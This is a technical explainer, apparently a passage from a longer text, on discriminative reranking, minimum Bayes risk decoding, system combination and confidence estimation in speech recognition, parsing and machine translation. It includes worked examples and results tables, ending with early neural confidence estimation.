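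Even so, MERT can settle on a poor set of weights. It finds the lowest error along each line it searches, but a better set may lie in a direction it never tries. Macherey and colleagues replaced the N-best lists with lattices, which include many more candidates. Their method needed fewer rounds of translation and gave moderate gains in BLEU.

The lattice version is feasible because only a few candidates can score highest as γ changes. The earlier lattice of 1,024 sentences has two possible words at each of ten positions. Each position switches from one word to the other at most once as γ changes, so there are at most ten switches, and at most eleven sentences can score highest. Macherey and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind, which grows with the number of links in the lattice, not the number of sentences.

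According to the online survey *Parameter Tuning*, MERT became the popular way to set the weights of translation systems. It suited systems with a dozen or so features, but it searches along one line at a time, and with thousands of features there are too many directions to try.

### Parse reranking and half a million features

Parsing researchers had already faced that problem. A statistical parser builds a tree of phrases through a sequence of small decisions, each with its own probability, and any new kind of evidence has to fit into this sequence. For instance, nearly every English sentence contains a verb, but a hidden Markov model that labels parts of speech would need twice as many states to track whether one had appeared yet. A reranker can check the finished analysis for a verb.

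Michael Collins introduced a reranker of this kind in 2000. The full account came in 2005 from Collins and Koo, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*. They used Collins's earlier parser to produce an average of 27 trees for each of 36,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, about a million trees in all. The score of a tree x was

F(x) = α₀L(x) + α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + …

where L(x) is the parser's own log probability and each h is 1 if the tree contains some particular pattern and 0 otherwise. A pattern might be a grammar rule, a pair of neighbouring phrases, or "president of U.S." as a noun, preposition and noun.

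For each sentence, the tree closest to the human analysis served as the correct one. Its margin over a competitor j is M_j = F(correct) − F(j), which is negative if the reranker puts the competitor ahead. Collins and Koo compared two losses, both built from these margins and summed over the training sentences:

softmax loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−M_j))

boosting loss = Σ s_j e^(−M_j)

The softmax loss is the negative log probability of the correct tree in a log-linear model restricted to the list, so it is essentially the loss that Och and Ney minimised. In the boosting loss, the weight s_j is the difference in quality between the correct tree and tree j, so confusing the correct tree with a very bad one is penalised more than confusing it with a slightly worse one. These weights improved accuracy slightly on the development data.

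Boosting changes one feature's weight at a time. It considers every pair made up of a correct tree and a competitor. For a given feature, W⁺ is the total loss from pairs where only the correct tree has the feature, and W⁻ is the total from pairs where only the competitor has it. Leaving aside a small smoothing term, the best change to the weight is

½ log(W⁺ / W⁻)

Rayner and colleagues had used similar counts to score phrases in speech recognition in 1994. Boosting, however, updates the importance of each pair as it goes, so it does not count the same evidence twice. Suppose a feature favours the correct tree in nine pairs and the competitor in one, with every margin at zero and every s_j equal to 1. The feature's weight rises by ½ log 9, or about 1.1. Each of the nine pairs then contributes a third as much loss as before, and the remaining pair contributes three times as much. Both groups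 now contribute a total loss of 3, so another feature with the same pattern would gain no weight.

After 90,386 rounds, 11,673 features had weights other than zero. Accuracy on the test set rose from 88.2% to 89.75%, which removed 13% of the errors. (These figures are F-measures, which combine the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that it finds.)

Collins and Koo preferred boosting mainly for its speed. On a smaller data set, 10,000 rounds of boosting took 40 minutes, while 3,500 rounds of a similar feature-by-feature method with the softmax loss took 20 hours. The two methods were about equally accurate.

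Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, reranked the output of a parser that Eugene Charniak had published in 2000. Without reranking, this parser was already almost as accurate as the older parser was with it. Reranking raised its accuracy from 89.7% to 91.0%, nearly as large an improvement as before, which suggests that the earlier gain did not come only from making up for the older parser's weaknesses.

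They used the softmax loss with over a million features. They adjusted all the weights together instead of selecting features one by one, and added a penalty on the squares of the weights to discourage large values based on little evidence. When several trees on a list were equally good, the loss rewarded their combined probability.

Better lists also helped, raising the same reranker's score from 90.4% with lists from Collins's parser to 91.0% with the new ones. However, an oracle choosing from the new lists would have scored 96.8%. The reranker closed less than a fifth of the gap to that score, a slightly smaller share than Rayner and colleagues had closed in speech recognition with far fewer features.

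### The perceptron in speech recognition

The perceptron is simpler than either of these methods. It goes through the training examples one at a time and changes the weights only when the wrong candidate comes first:

new weights = old weights + features of the correct candidate − features of the winner

If the correct candidate contains "a list of" and the winner contains "a list the", the first phrase's weight goes up by 1 and the second's goes down by 1. Anything the two candidates share cancels out. At the end, the method averages the weights from every step, which makes them less sensitive to the last few examples.

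*Corrective Language Modeling for Large Vocabulary ASR with the Perceptron Algorithm* (Roark, Saraclar and Collins, 2004) applied the perceptron algorithm to Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. The training data consisted of 276,726 utterances, each with a lattice of possible transcripts. The features were the recogniser's score and all sequences of one, two or three words.

Even an enormous number of wrong transcripts in a lattice does not necessarily slow training. If some set of weights ranks every training example correctly, the perceptron makes at most R²/δ² mistakes before it finds such a set, regardless of the number of candidates. R is an upper bound on how much the features of a correct and an incorrect candidate can differ, and δ is the smallest margin that the best weights achieve. In practice, more candidates can still make it harder to separate right from wrong,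 but Roark and colleagues needed only one or two passes through the data.

Word error rate fell from 39.2% to 37.9%. Lists of 1,000 candidates worked about as well as full lattices, while shorter lists gave smaller gains. Adding three-word sequences to single words and pairs helped very little.

The choice of correct answer also mattered. Roark and colleagues used the transcript in the lattice with the fewest errors as the correct answer. Using the human transcript instead made the result 0.4 points worse, even with the best settings. This may be because the human transcript often contained words missing from the lattice, and it doesn't help to train a reranker to prefer a candidate it will never receive.

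### Ranking translations in pairs

In translation, it is harder to say which candidate is correct. *Oracle-based Training for Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation* (Srivastava, Ma and Way, 2011) lists a system's English translations of the French question "N'y a-t-il pas ici deux poids, deux mesures?" The system ranked "is there not here two weights, two measures?" first and "is there not a case of double standards here?" seventh. The seventh candidate was much closer to the human translation, but so was the tenth, which had the same words as the seventh in a different order. It would be arbitrary to treat one of these two as right and the other as wrong.

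Libin Shen, Anoop Sarkar and Franz Och tried two alternatives in 2004, using features from the 2003 Johns Hopkins workshop on reranking. Srivastava and colleagues describe one as a splitting method similar to the perceptron and the other as ordinal regression with uneven margins. Splitting separates the good translations on each list from the bad ones, without choosing a single best one. Ordinal regression learns the order of the candidates. Uneven margins require a wider gap between some ranks than others, so that training can concentrate on the differences that matter most, usually those near the top.

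In 2011, Mark Hopkins and Jonathan May reduced the problem to comparing two translations at a time. Their method, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), takes two candidates for the same sentence and uses a sentence-level version of BLEU to decide which is better. It then looks for weights that give the better one a higher score:

λ · (h(better) − h(worse)) > 0

PRO treats choosing the better of two candidates as a classification problem. The input is the difference between their features, so any standard program for training a linear classifier can solve it. A list of 1,000 candidates contains 499,500 pairs, and PRO uses only a sample of them. Unlike MERT, PRO can handle thousands of features. By 2013, lecturers were teaching the two methods side by side, as in MT Marathon's *Discriminative Training of Translation Models* (2013).

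A much cruder method shows why training needs repeated correction. Srivastava and colleagues took the average features of the best candidates, subtracted the average features of the system's first choices, and added the difference to the existing weights. This resembles a single perceptron step for the whole data set. With lists of 1,000, BLEU fell from 32.47 to 31.84, although another measure, METEOR, rose very slightly. The new weights moved many of the best candidates up their lists but moved a similar number of them down.

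### What each loss does to the same list

Suppose that a reranker gives three candidates scores of 2, 1 and 0, and only the second is correct. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

- List-wise softmax: −log(e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰)) = 1.41
- Pairwise logistic: log(1 + e^(2−1)) + log(1 + e^(0−1)) = 1.31 + 0.31 = 1.63, after rounding
- Pointwise logistic: log(1 + e²) + log(1 + e⁻¹) + log(1 + e⁰) = 2.13 + 0.31 + 0.69 = 3.13

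The softmax loss treats the list as one decision. The pairwise loss compares the correct candidate with each wrong one, and the pointwise loss judges every candidate separately as right or wrong. A larger total does not mean a worse method, since the losses add up different things. What matters is how strongly each loss pushes the scores up or down, which its slope gives:

| Training method | Wrong, score 2 | Correct, score 1 | Wrong, score 0 |
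|---|---|---|---|
| List-wise softmax | −0.67 | +0.76 | −0.09 |
| Pairwise logistic | −0.73 | +1.00 | −0.27 |
| Pointwise logistic | −0.88 | +0.27 | −0.50 |
| Perceptron | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Softmax training increases the correct candidate's share of the total probability. It lowers the score of the leading wrong candidate the most and barely changes the score of the last-place candidate. Pairwise training also corrects the leading mistake, but more of its update goes to widening the gap between the correct candidate and one it already outscores. The perceptron update does not use the last-place candidate.

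Pointwise training pushes the last candidate's score down quite hard, even though the candidate can't rank any lower, because its score of 0 means a 50% probability of being correct, which is too high for a wrong answer. It pushes the correct candidate's score up only a little because that score of 1 already means a 73% probability.

Adding 10 to all three scores doesn't change their order, the softmax loss or the pairwise loss. But it raises the pointwise loss from 3.13 to about 22, because the reranker now gives each of two wrong answers a probability of almost 1 of being right.

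Pointwise training teaches a reranker absolute scores, which are useful when a system has to compare answers to different questions or reject a whole list, but may waste effort if it only has to choose from one list. Pointwise training can also use lists on which every candidate is wrong, whereas the other methods need at least one candidate that is better than the rest. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 is pointwise, since it learned from solutions individually labelled right or wrong.

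MERT would count one error here until the second candidate scored higher than the first, and none after that, however small the margin.

### Candidates from sentences the generator had not memorised

All these methods need lists of candidates for sentences with known answers. The generator's training data can supply these sentences, but the generator does unusually well on them. Its lists therefore contain too few mistakes, and its scores look more reliable than they will be on new sentences.

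Translation systems of the 2000s show how this happens. They stored phrases and estimated the probability of each translation from counts:

P(source phrase | English phrase) = times the two occur together / times the English phrase occurs

A long English phrase that occurs only once in the training data has one translation there, so that translation gets a probability of 100%. It is also perfect when the system translates the sentence the phrase came from. Training on such sentences would therefore give a large weight to long memorised phrases, but Neubig and Watanabe (2016) point out in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that these phrases will not appear in new text.

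With a small number of features, the usual remedy was to fit the weights on about a thousand held-out sentences, though Och and Ney used 276. Larger feature sets need more data. Neubig and Watanabe describe leaving-one-out, which subtracts a sentence's own contribution from the counts before translating it. A phrase that occurred once, in that sentence, then has a count of zero, as if the sentence had not been in the training data.

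The more general remedy is cross-validation. Collins and Koo divided their 36,000 training sentences into blocks of 2,000 and parsed each block with a parser trained on the other 34,000. Every sentence then had a list of candidate parses from a parser not trained on it, and the reranker could still learn from all 36,000. Charniak and Johnson did the same with twenty blocks.

Roark and colleagues divided their speech data into 28 parts and produced the lattices for each part with a language model built from the other 27. They did not retrain the acoustic model, because they considered language models much more prone to memorising. The perceptron gave a 1.3-point gain with the data separated this way, but no improvement when they left each utterance in its own language model's training data.

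Most of that gain disappeared after the full recogniser applied another rescoring pass, which handled silence better and replaced the trigram language model with one that used six-word sequences. The perceptron's advantage shrank from 1.3 points to 0.5. Roark and colleagues blamed a related mismatch between training and use, since the perceptron had learned to correct only the first pass's mistakes. The six-word model may also have corrected some of the same mistakes. They suggested making the training lattices more like the output of the rescoring pass. This would address the mismatch, but the perceptron still could not gain from correcting mistakes that the stronger language model had already removed.

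## What is minimum Bayes risk decoding, and is majority voting an instance of it?

Minimum error rate training uses a measure of errors to set a system's weights, but the system still returns the candidate with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses the error measure to choose the candidate. It keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and returns the candidate with the lowest expected error under those probabilities.

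The minimum Bayes risk principle comes from Bayesian decision theory, which *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) traces to the eighteenth century. Parsing and speech researchers began using it in the 1990s, and translation researchers followed. The same paper proves that self-consistency, the majority vote over a language model's sampled answers, is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding.

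### Deriving the rule

Let L(y, y′) be the loss from returning y′ when the right output is y. In speech recognition, this could be the number of word errors. If a system returns δ(x) for the input x, its average loss over all inputs is

Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y | x) L(y, δ(x))

The output for one input affects only that input's inner sum. The average is therefore lowest when the system minimises each inner sum separately:

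ŷ = the y′ with the lowest Σ_y p(y | x) L(y, y′)

This sum is the risk of y′. Computing it requires no reference answer, because every output the model considers possible serves as a reference, weighted by its probability. Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004) derive the rule this way in *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They add that the true probabilities are unknown, so a recogniser has to use estimates from its own acoustic and language models. The rule is optimal only to the extent that these estimates are accurate.

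Now suppose that the loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. The risk of y′ is then the total probability of all the other outputs:

Σ_{y ≠ y′} p(y | x) = 1 − p(y′ | x)

Under 0-1 loss, the expected loss is lowest for the most probable output, so minimum Bayes risk decoding reduces to MAP decoding. Kumar and Byrne, in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe this loss as very harsh, since a good translation that differs from the reference by one word receives the same penalty as a terrible one.

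A loss that gives partial credit can change the result. Suppose that a recogniser has three candidates for a short recording:

| Candidate | Probability | Expected word errors |
|---|---|---|
| call them now | 0.40 | 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.45 |
| tall men now | 0.35 | 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05 |
| tall men know | 0.25 | 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.55 |

MAP decoding returns "call them now", the candidate most likely to be completely right. But if it is wrong, at least two of its three words are wrong. "Tall men now" shares one word with the first candidate and two with the third, so it has the lowest expected error. Choosing it instead lowers the chance of a perfect transcript from 40% to 35%.

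The best output may not be on the N-best list. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System Combination* (Xu, Povey and colleagues, 2010) gives an example where a model allows only three sentences: "A B C" with probability 0.4, and "A D X" and "A D Y" with 0.3 each. The sentence with the fewest expected word errors is "A D C", at 1.0. The model gives it zero probability, but it has exactly one word error whichever of the three sentences is correct.

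### When the rule changes anything

For word errors, MBR and MAP decoding can disagree only if no candidate has more than half of the probability. Let m be the most probable output and z some other output. Returning z instead of m adds L(m, z) errors whenever m is right. When m is wrong, the switch can save at most L(m, z) errors, because turning one sentence into another never takes more edits than going through a third. The risk therefore rises by at least

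(2p(m) − 1) × L(m, z)

and this cannot be negative if p(m) is at least one half. So MBR decoding can help only on inputs where the model is quite unsure.

The scale of the probabilities therefore matters. MAP decoding depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a positive constant has no effect, but in MBR decoding it can change the output. In the broadcast-news list earlier, the top two totals differed by 8.05. If the totals are read as natural logarithms, the first sentence is about 3,100 times as probable as the second, and the MBR rule could hardly ever choose anything else. Dividing both totals by 15, the language-model weight, reduces the ratio to about 1.7.

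In *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (2000), Mangu, Brill and Stolcke used a recogniser with a language-model weight of 12 and got the best results by leaving the language score unscaled and dividing the acoustic score by 12. A common explanation is that hidden Markov models treat neighbouring frames of sound as independent evidence when they are not, which makes the acoustic model far too confident.

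### The first uses in speech recognition

*Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring* (Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub, 1997) applied the rule to N-best lists. They estimated each candidate's probability by normalizing scores over the list, computed its expected word error against all the others, and returned the candidate with the lowest expected error. This improved recognition on two collections of spontaneous speech. They argued that MAP decoding does the most harm when error rates are high, because the sentence most likely to be entirely correct may then not be the one with the fewest wrong words.

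According to Xu and colleagues, the selected candidate was usually among the original top ten, although estimating its risk required a much longer list. A system can therefore choose from one set of candidates and judge them against a different set of outputs. Later work calls these the hypothesis set and the evidence set.

Comparing every candidate with every other takes 90,000 comparisons for a list of 300, each of which requires aligning two sentences. Mangu and colleagues reduce this work by dropping a candidate as soon as its running total exceeds the lowest complete total so far. On telephone conversations, computing time then grew in proportion to the length of the list instead of its square.

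Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, searched lattices instead of N-best lists for the sentence with the lowest risk. This reduced word error rate modestly but significantly, for about the same amount of computation. Their fuller 2000 paper also changed the loss to optimise a score for finding names in transcripts, which improved a system's ability to find them. Shafran and Byrne (2004), in *Task-specific minimum Bayes-risk decoding using learned edit distance*, learned the loss from data. On telephone conversations, this lowered word error rate by about 1 point compared with MAP decoding and 0.6 points compared with the ordinary edit distance.

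### Confusion networks

The sum is hard to compute over a lattice because the number of errors between two sentences depends on how their words align, and one extra word near the beginning can shift everything after it. The calculation therefore can't be done separately for each part of the lattice.

Mangu and colleagues solved this by lining up all the sentences in the lattice at once:

1. Remove words whose probability is below 0.001. Even a very improbable path can otherwise stop two competing words from lining up.
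2. Merge copies of the same word that overlap in time.
3. Merge different words that compete for the same place, starting with the most probable and most similar in sound.
4. At each position, add up the probabilities of the paths that contain each word. Any remaining probability belongs to having no word there.
5. Return the most probable word, or no word, at each position.

The result of the fourth step is a confusion network, a row of positions with a few alternatives at each. The expected number of errors is now a sum over positions:

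expected errors = Σᵢ (1 − probability of the word chosen at position i)

Each term can be minimised separately, so the last step takes the most probable word. In the three-word example above, "tall" and "men" each have a probability of 0.60 and "now" has 0.75. The shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 1.05, the same risk as before.

The common alignment can overstate the distance between two sentences, but the average difference was only 0.15 errors per utterance.

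In a real ten-best list from Mangu and colleagues, the most probable sentence was "I do inside", with a probability of 0.16. The speaker had said "I'm doing fine", so every word was wrong. "By doing fine" had a probability of only 0.11, but its words also occurred in many of the other candidates, so its expected number of correct words was higher, at 1.22 against 0.79 for "I do inside". It had only one wrong word.

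The gains over whole test sets were smaller:

| Method | Word error rate, telephone | Sentences with an error, telephone | Word error rate, broadcast news |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP decoding | 38.5% | 65.3% | 33.1% |
| MBR with up to 300 candidates | 37.9% | 65.6% | 33.0% |
| Confusion network | 37.3% | 65.8% | 32.5% |

Fewer words were wrong, but slightly more sentences contained a mistake. Xu and colleagues expect this trade-off in general and warn against tuning too closely to word error rate, which may only approximate what users care about. Fewer wrong words means less to correct in a dictated letter, but a voice command may be useless unless every word is right.

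On broadcast news, the confusion network lowered word error rate by 0.7 points for utterances of more than 25 words and by 0.3 points for shorter ones. Lists of a fixed length gave almost no gain on this data, probably because longer sentences need longer lists.

To find out why lattices did better, Mangu and colleagues took word probabilities from the lattice but allowed only sentences on the N-best list as output. The error rate on telephone speech was 37.6%, halfway between the list and lattice results, so about half of the lattice's advantage came from better estimates of risk and the rest from having more sentences to choose from.

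The best path through each of these lattices would have given an error rate of 9.5%. The confusion network closed only about 4% of the gap between MAP decoding and this oracle. It makes better use of the recogniser's existing probabilities but adds no new information about what the speaker said.

Novosad's 2026 experiment with RoBERTa's scores was also MBR decoding, with character errors as the loss. It removed about 9% of the word errors, compared with 3% for the confusion network on telephone speech. The two gains are not directly comparable, and part of Novosad's may come from RoBERTa's extra information rather than the MBR rule.

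### ROVER and votes between recognisers

A confusion network combines the alternatives from one recogniser. Fiscus (1997), in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, had already combined the outputs of several recognisers in a similar way. His system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ROVER, lines up one transcript from each recogniser in a single network and takes a vote at each position.

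Suppose that someone says "book a table for four" and three recognisers return:

- book a cable for four
- look a table for four
- book a table for more

Each transcript has one mistake, but every correct word has at least two votes, so the combined transcript has no errors. The vote works here because the recognisers made different mistakes. If two had output "cable", the combined transcript would have been wrong. Fiscus reported that the combined output often had a lower error rate than any individual system.

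Goel and colleagues showed that this kind of voting is also MBR decoding. They divide each sentence into segments and assume that its loss is the sum of the segment losses. If each segment holds at most one word, and the loss is 1 for a wrong word and 0 for a right one, the lowest-risk choice is the most probable word in each segment. Averaging the probabilities from several recognisers makes this choice a vote among them.

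Dividing sentences so finely fixes which words line up and can overstate the distance between two sentences. Goel and colleagues therefore developed e-ROVER, which keeps single-word segments where one word is clearly ahead and joins neighbouring uncertain segments so that the system can compare whole phrases there.

They tested this on Czech radio broadcasts, combining lists of 250 candidates from three systems. The best single system had a word error rate of 29.22%. Voting word by word reduced this by 3.28 points, and e-ROVER reduced it by another 0.56 points. Combining systems therefore reduced errors much more than refining the loss did. All three systems drew on the same two acoustic models, since one system rescored another's output, so the gain did not require completely independent recognisers.

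### From word errors to BLEU

Kumar and Byrne brought MBR decoding to machine translation in 2004. They rescored lists of 1,000 English translations of Chinese news, using a different loss each time. One was 1 minus the BLEU score for a sentence. Others counted word errors, with or without regard to word order, and a fourth compared the grammatical structure of two translations. They then evaluated every output with every measure:

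| Loss used to choose | BLEU | Word error rate | Word error rate, ignoring order | Grammatical tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MAP decoding) | 31.2 | 64.9% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| 1 − BLEU | 31.5 | 65.1% | 41.1% | 68.9% |
| Word errors | 31.3 | 64.3% | 40.8% | 68.5% |
| Word errors, ignoring order | 31.3 | 64.6% | 40.4% | 68.6% |
| Grammatical tree | 30.7 | 64.1% | 41.1% | 68.0% |

In three of the four columns, using the column's own measure as the loss gave the best result. Optimising the grammatical measure lowered BLEU by 0.5 points, so the choice of loss mattered. The differences are small, though. The gain of 0.3 BLEU points is no larger than the margin of error, which Kumar and Byrne calculated at a lenient 70% confidence level.

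Tromble, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, extended the method to lattices. Their Arabic–English lattices held about 10⁸¹ translations on average, far too many to compare in pairs. They replaced BLEU with an approximation that adds up separate contributions from each word sequence w of up to four words:

score(e′) = θ₀ × length of e′ + Σ_w θ_w × (times w occurs in e′) × p(w)

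Here p(w) is the probability that the correct translation contains w, which is the total probability of all lattice paths that include w. The sum now runs over the distinct word sequences in the lattice, which are few enough to make it computable.

The weights come from the average precision of earlier translations. With the values for Arabic, scaled so that each word of output subtracts 1 from the score, a single word that is certain to match adds 0.29. A certain two-word sequence adds 0.41, a three-word sequence 0.57 and a four-word sequence 0.79. Adding a word therefore raises the score only if the word forms probable sequences with its neighbours.

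Tromble and colleagues also varied where the candidates and the evidence came from. These are the BLEU scores:

| Candidates | Evidence | Arabic–English | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP decoding | none | 43.7 | 27.9 | 41.4 |
| 1,000-best list | 1,000-best list | 44.2 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| Lattice | 1,000-best list | 44.1 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| 1,000-best list | Lattice | 44.6 | 28.5 | 42.6 |
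| Lattice | Lattice | 44.9 | 28.5 | 42.6 |

Extra evidence accounted for most of the improvement. Choosing from the whole lattice instead of the list helped only for Arabic, and only when the evidence also came from the lattice. A list of 1,000 good translations usually contained one about as good as the lattice's best, but it gave a poorer estimate of which one that was. (The older method, with ordinary sentence-level BLEU and the 1,000-best list, scored 43.9, 28.3 and 42.0.)

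Tromble and colleagues also had to flatten this system's probabilities, because minimum error rate training had given the top translation a very high one. They multiplied the log scores by 0.1 or 0.2 before applying the rule. Translation researchers later revived MBR decoding with neural models and replaced BLEU with learned quality scores.

### Self-consistency

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency in 2022. They prompted a language model to write out its reasoning before each answer, then took a majority vote on the answers alone.

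Their largest model, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues had published with their verifier, its accuracy rose from 56.5% with one solution to 74.4% with a vote over 40 solutions. Unlike a verifier, voting needs no training on solutions labelled right or wrong.

Suppose that a model can solve a problem in four ways:

| Solution path | Probability | Final answer |
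|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 24 |
| B | 0.25 | 18 |
| C | 0.20 | 18 |
| D | 0.25 | 17 |

MAP decoding returns path A and the answer 24. But 18 has a total probability of 0.45, so it gets the most votes in a large sample. Among 40 samples, the answer 18 should get about 18 votes and the answer 24 about 12. By chance, 24 would still tie or win roughly 15% of the time with 40 samples, but almost never with 400.

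Bertsch and colleagues prove the connection with MBR decoding by writing the rule in terms of gain instead of loss. The gain is 1 if two solutions have the same final answer and 0 otherwise:

G(y, y′) = 1 if answer(y) = answer(y′), and 0 if not

The expected gain of a solution y′ is then the total probability of all the solutions that share its answer. Nobody can add up every possible solution, so the method estimates this from m samples:

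expected gain of y′ ≈ (number of samples with the same answer as y′) / m

Any solution that gives the most frequent answer therefore has the highest expected gain. Majority voting over sampled answers is MBR decoding with this gain, apart from sampling error in the estimated gain.

It is, however, a very simple case. If the outputs are the answers and not the full solutions, the loss is again 0 for a match and 1 for anything else, and MBR decoding with that loss is just MAP decoding. Self-consistency returns the most probable answer after adding up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching it:

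P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning, answer | question)

where the sum runs over every possible line of reasoning. The partial credit that separates MBR from MAP decoding in speech and translation plays no part.

Chow and Schwartz's N-best algorithm used a sum like this for paths that differed only in timing, and self-consistency does the same for lines of reasoning that reach the same answer. But a recogniser could calculate its sum during the search, whereas a language model has too many possible lines of reasoning to do this and can only sample them.

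### Why sampling works better than beam search

Wang and colleagues found that voting worked better with sampled solutions than with the outputs of beam search, even though beam search looks for the most probable solutions. Bertsch and colleagues attribute this to the evidence set, since samples drawn directly from the model's probabilities, unlike beam search outputs, give an unbiased estimate of how probable each answer is.

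Suppose, as an extreme example, that 1,000 reasoning paths lead to the same answer, each with a probability of 0.0005, for a total of 0.50. One other path has a probability of 0.10, and twenty more, each with a different answer, have a probability of 0.02 each. A beam that keeps the ten most probable paths contains none of the thousand, so the model's most probable answer gets no votes. About half of random samples would give that answer.

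The explanation also fits Wang and colleagues' other comparisons. Their best settings were among those closest to plain sampling, with a temperature of 0.7 and only the least likely tokens excluded. But these settings still pick likely tokens more often than plain sampling would. Bertsch and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues did not try plain sampling, and suggest it might have worked even better.

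That prediction does not follow from the equivalence alone. An unbiased sample accurately reflects the model's probabilities, but those probabilities may be wrong. The speech and translation systems did better with flatter probabilities than those their scores gave, while a temperature of 0.7 makes a language model's probabilities sharper. In each case, researchers had to find a good setting by experiment.

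### Voting on answers that never match

Majority voting only works when different samples can give the same answer. If a model writes forty summaries of an article, all forty will probably differ and each will get one vote. MBR decoding solves this by using a gain that gives partial credit for partial matches.

Researchers have done this in several ways, often without using the name MBR. Bertsch and colleagues list a 2023 version of self-consistency for open-ended text that compares samples by the word sequences they share. A 2022 method for writing computer programs runs the samples and counts how often they produce the same results, so two programs written differently can still count as agreeing. Range voting, from 2020, scores every candidate by its similarity to every output, which is the MBR rule with equal weights.

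Bertsch and colleagues tested the rule on summaries of news articles. They drew 30 plain samples as evidence and 30 samples at a temperature of 0.5 as candidates. They measured gain with ROUGE-1, a score based on the individual words two summaries share. The chosen summaries scored 46.9 against human references, compared with 44.0 for always taking the most likely next token. Beam search scored 43.2 with a beam of five and 42.6 with a beam of ten, so widening the search for probable summaries lowered the score.

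A decoder that optimises ROUGE-1 has an advantage when ROUGE-1 is also the test. But the same summaries also scored higher on BERTScore, a neural measure of similarity, with 88.4 against 88.0, so the gain is less likely to have come only from exploiting ROUGE-1.

An earlier study with the same model and articles found MBR decoding worse than beam search when it used BEER, a translation metric, as the gain. Bertsch and colleagues also used BEER but got a ROUGE-1 score of 46.3, well above beam search. They think the candidates explain the difference. The earlier study reused its evidence samples as candidates, along with outputs from other methods, while Bertsch and colleagues drew a separate set of candidates at a lower temperature.

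The choice of candidates hardly mattered in the lattice results for translation, but every candidate there came from the top 1,000 or a pruned lattice, so most were probably reasonable. Plain samples from a language model include many poor outputs, and removing those from the candidates in advance can help, since candidates only need to be good. The evidence set still needs to represent the full range of outputs the model might produce.

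Length correction, another common practice in beam search, did not help MBR decoding when Bertsch and colleagues tested it with 50 samples for each set. Dividing the log probability by length lowered ROUGE-1 from 47.7 to 44.3. On Romanian–English translation, BLEU fell from 33.6 to 31.1, below beam search's 33.1. The correction gives some samples much more weight than others, which may have made the estimated risk less reliable.

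### When the most common answer is wrong

In the example with four solution paths, drawing more samples makes the vote more certain to return 18. If the correct answer is 17, accuracy on this problem therefore approaches zero. Coverage is still nearly perfect, because the chance that 17 never appears in 20 samples is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

ROVER is partly protected against this because its votes come from different recognisers, and one may be right where another is consistently wrong. In self-consistency, all the votes come from a single model, so sampling averages out random errors but not a misunderstanding that affects most of the solutions. Voting among several language models would be closer to ROVER, and Bertsch and colleagues show that the same rule covers this case when the models' probabilities are averaged.

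Changing the gain does not solve the problem either. If the loss is the numerical distance between answers, 18 still has the lowest risk in this example (2.05, against 2.55 for 17 and 4.45 for 24). To choose 17, a system would need evidence about the solutions beyond their frequencies, such as an arithmetic mistake in paths B and C.

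## How did neural translation come to rerank with learned quality scores?

In the 1990s, speech researchers already collected separate evidence about whether an output was right, a task they called confidence estimation. At first they used it mostly to spot keywords and reject words outside the recogniser's vocabulary, not to choose among candidates.

### A network that predicts whether a word is right

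In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition* (1997), Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a recognised word was correct. They counted a word as correct if the speaker had said it at about the time the recogniser placed it.

The network received 13 numbers for each word. Five measured how well the word fitted the audio, four came from language models, and three came from the recogniser's N-best list. The last was the number of speech sounds in the word, included because short words seemed more likely to be wrong.

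During training, the target was 1 for a correct word and 0 for a wrong one, and the loss was the squared difference between the target and the network's output. Suppose that words with a certain set of features are correct with probability p. If the network outputs c for them, its expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

This is lowest when c = p. A network that fits the data well therefore outputs a probability, even though every label it learned from was 0 or 1.

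Weintraub and colleagues trained it on about 20,500 words from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, and tested it on 2,400 others. The recogniser identified only 51% of the test words correctly, so accepting every word would have given an error rate of 48.9%. Accepting only words with a confidence above 0.5 reduced the error rate to 27.7%.

The best single feature was the share of the N-best list's total probability that belonged to candidates containing the word, which gave an error rate of 31.4% by itself. Removing it from the full network raised the error rate by nearly 2 points, while removing any other feature raised it by less than half a point. Much of the network's accuracy therefore came from the recogniser's own probabilities, added up much as they are in a confusion network.

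### Confidence estimation for translations

Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, brought confidence estimation to statistical translation. Their neural networks estimated whether a suggestion of up to four words would correctly continue a translation that a person was typing.

The same year, a team at the Johns Hopkins summer workshop studied whole sentences as well as words, using data from a Chinese–English evaluation. Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) reported the results in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*. They first had to decide what "correct" meant, since most machine translations are neither perfect nor entirely wrong.

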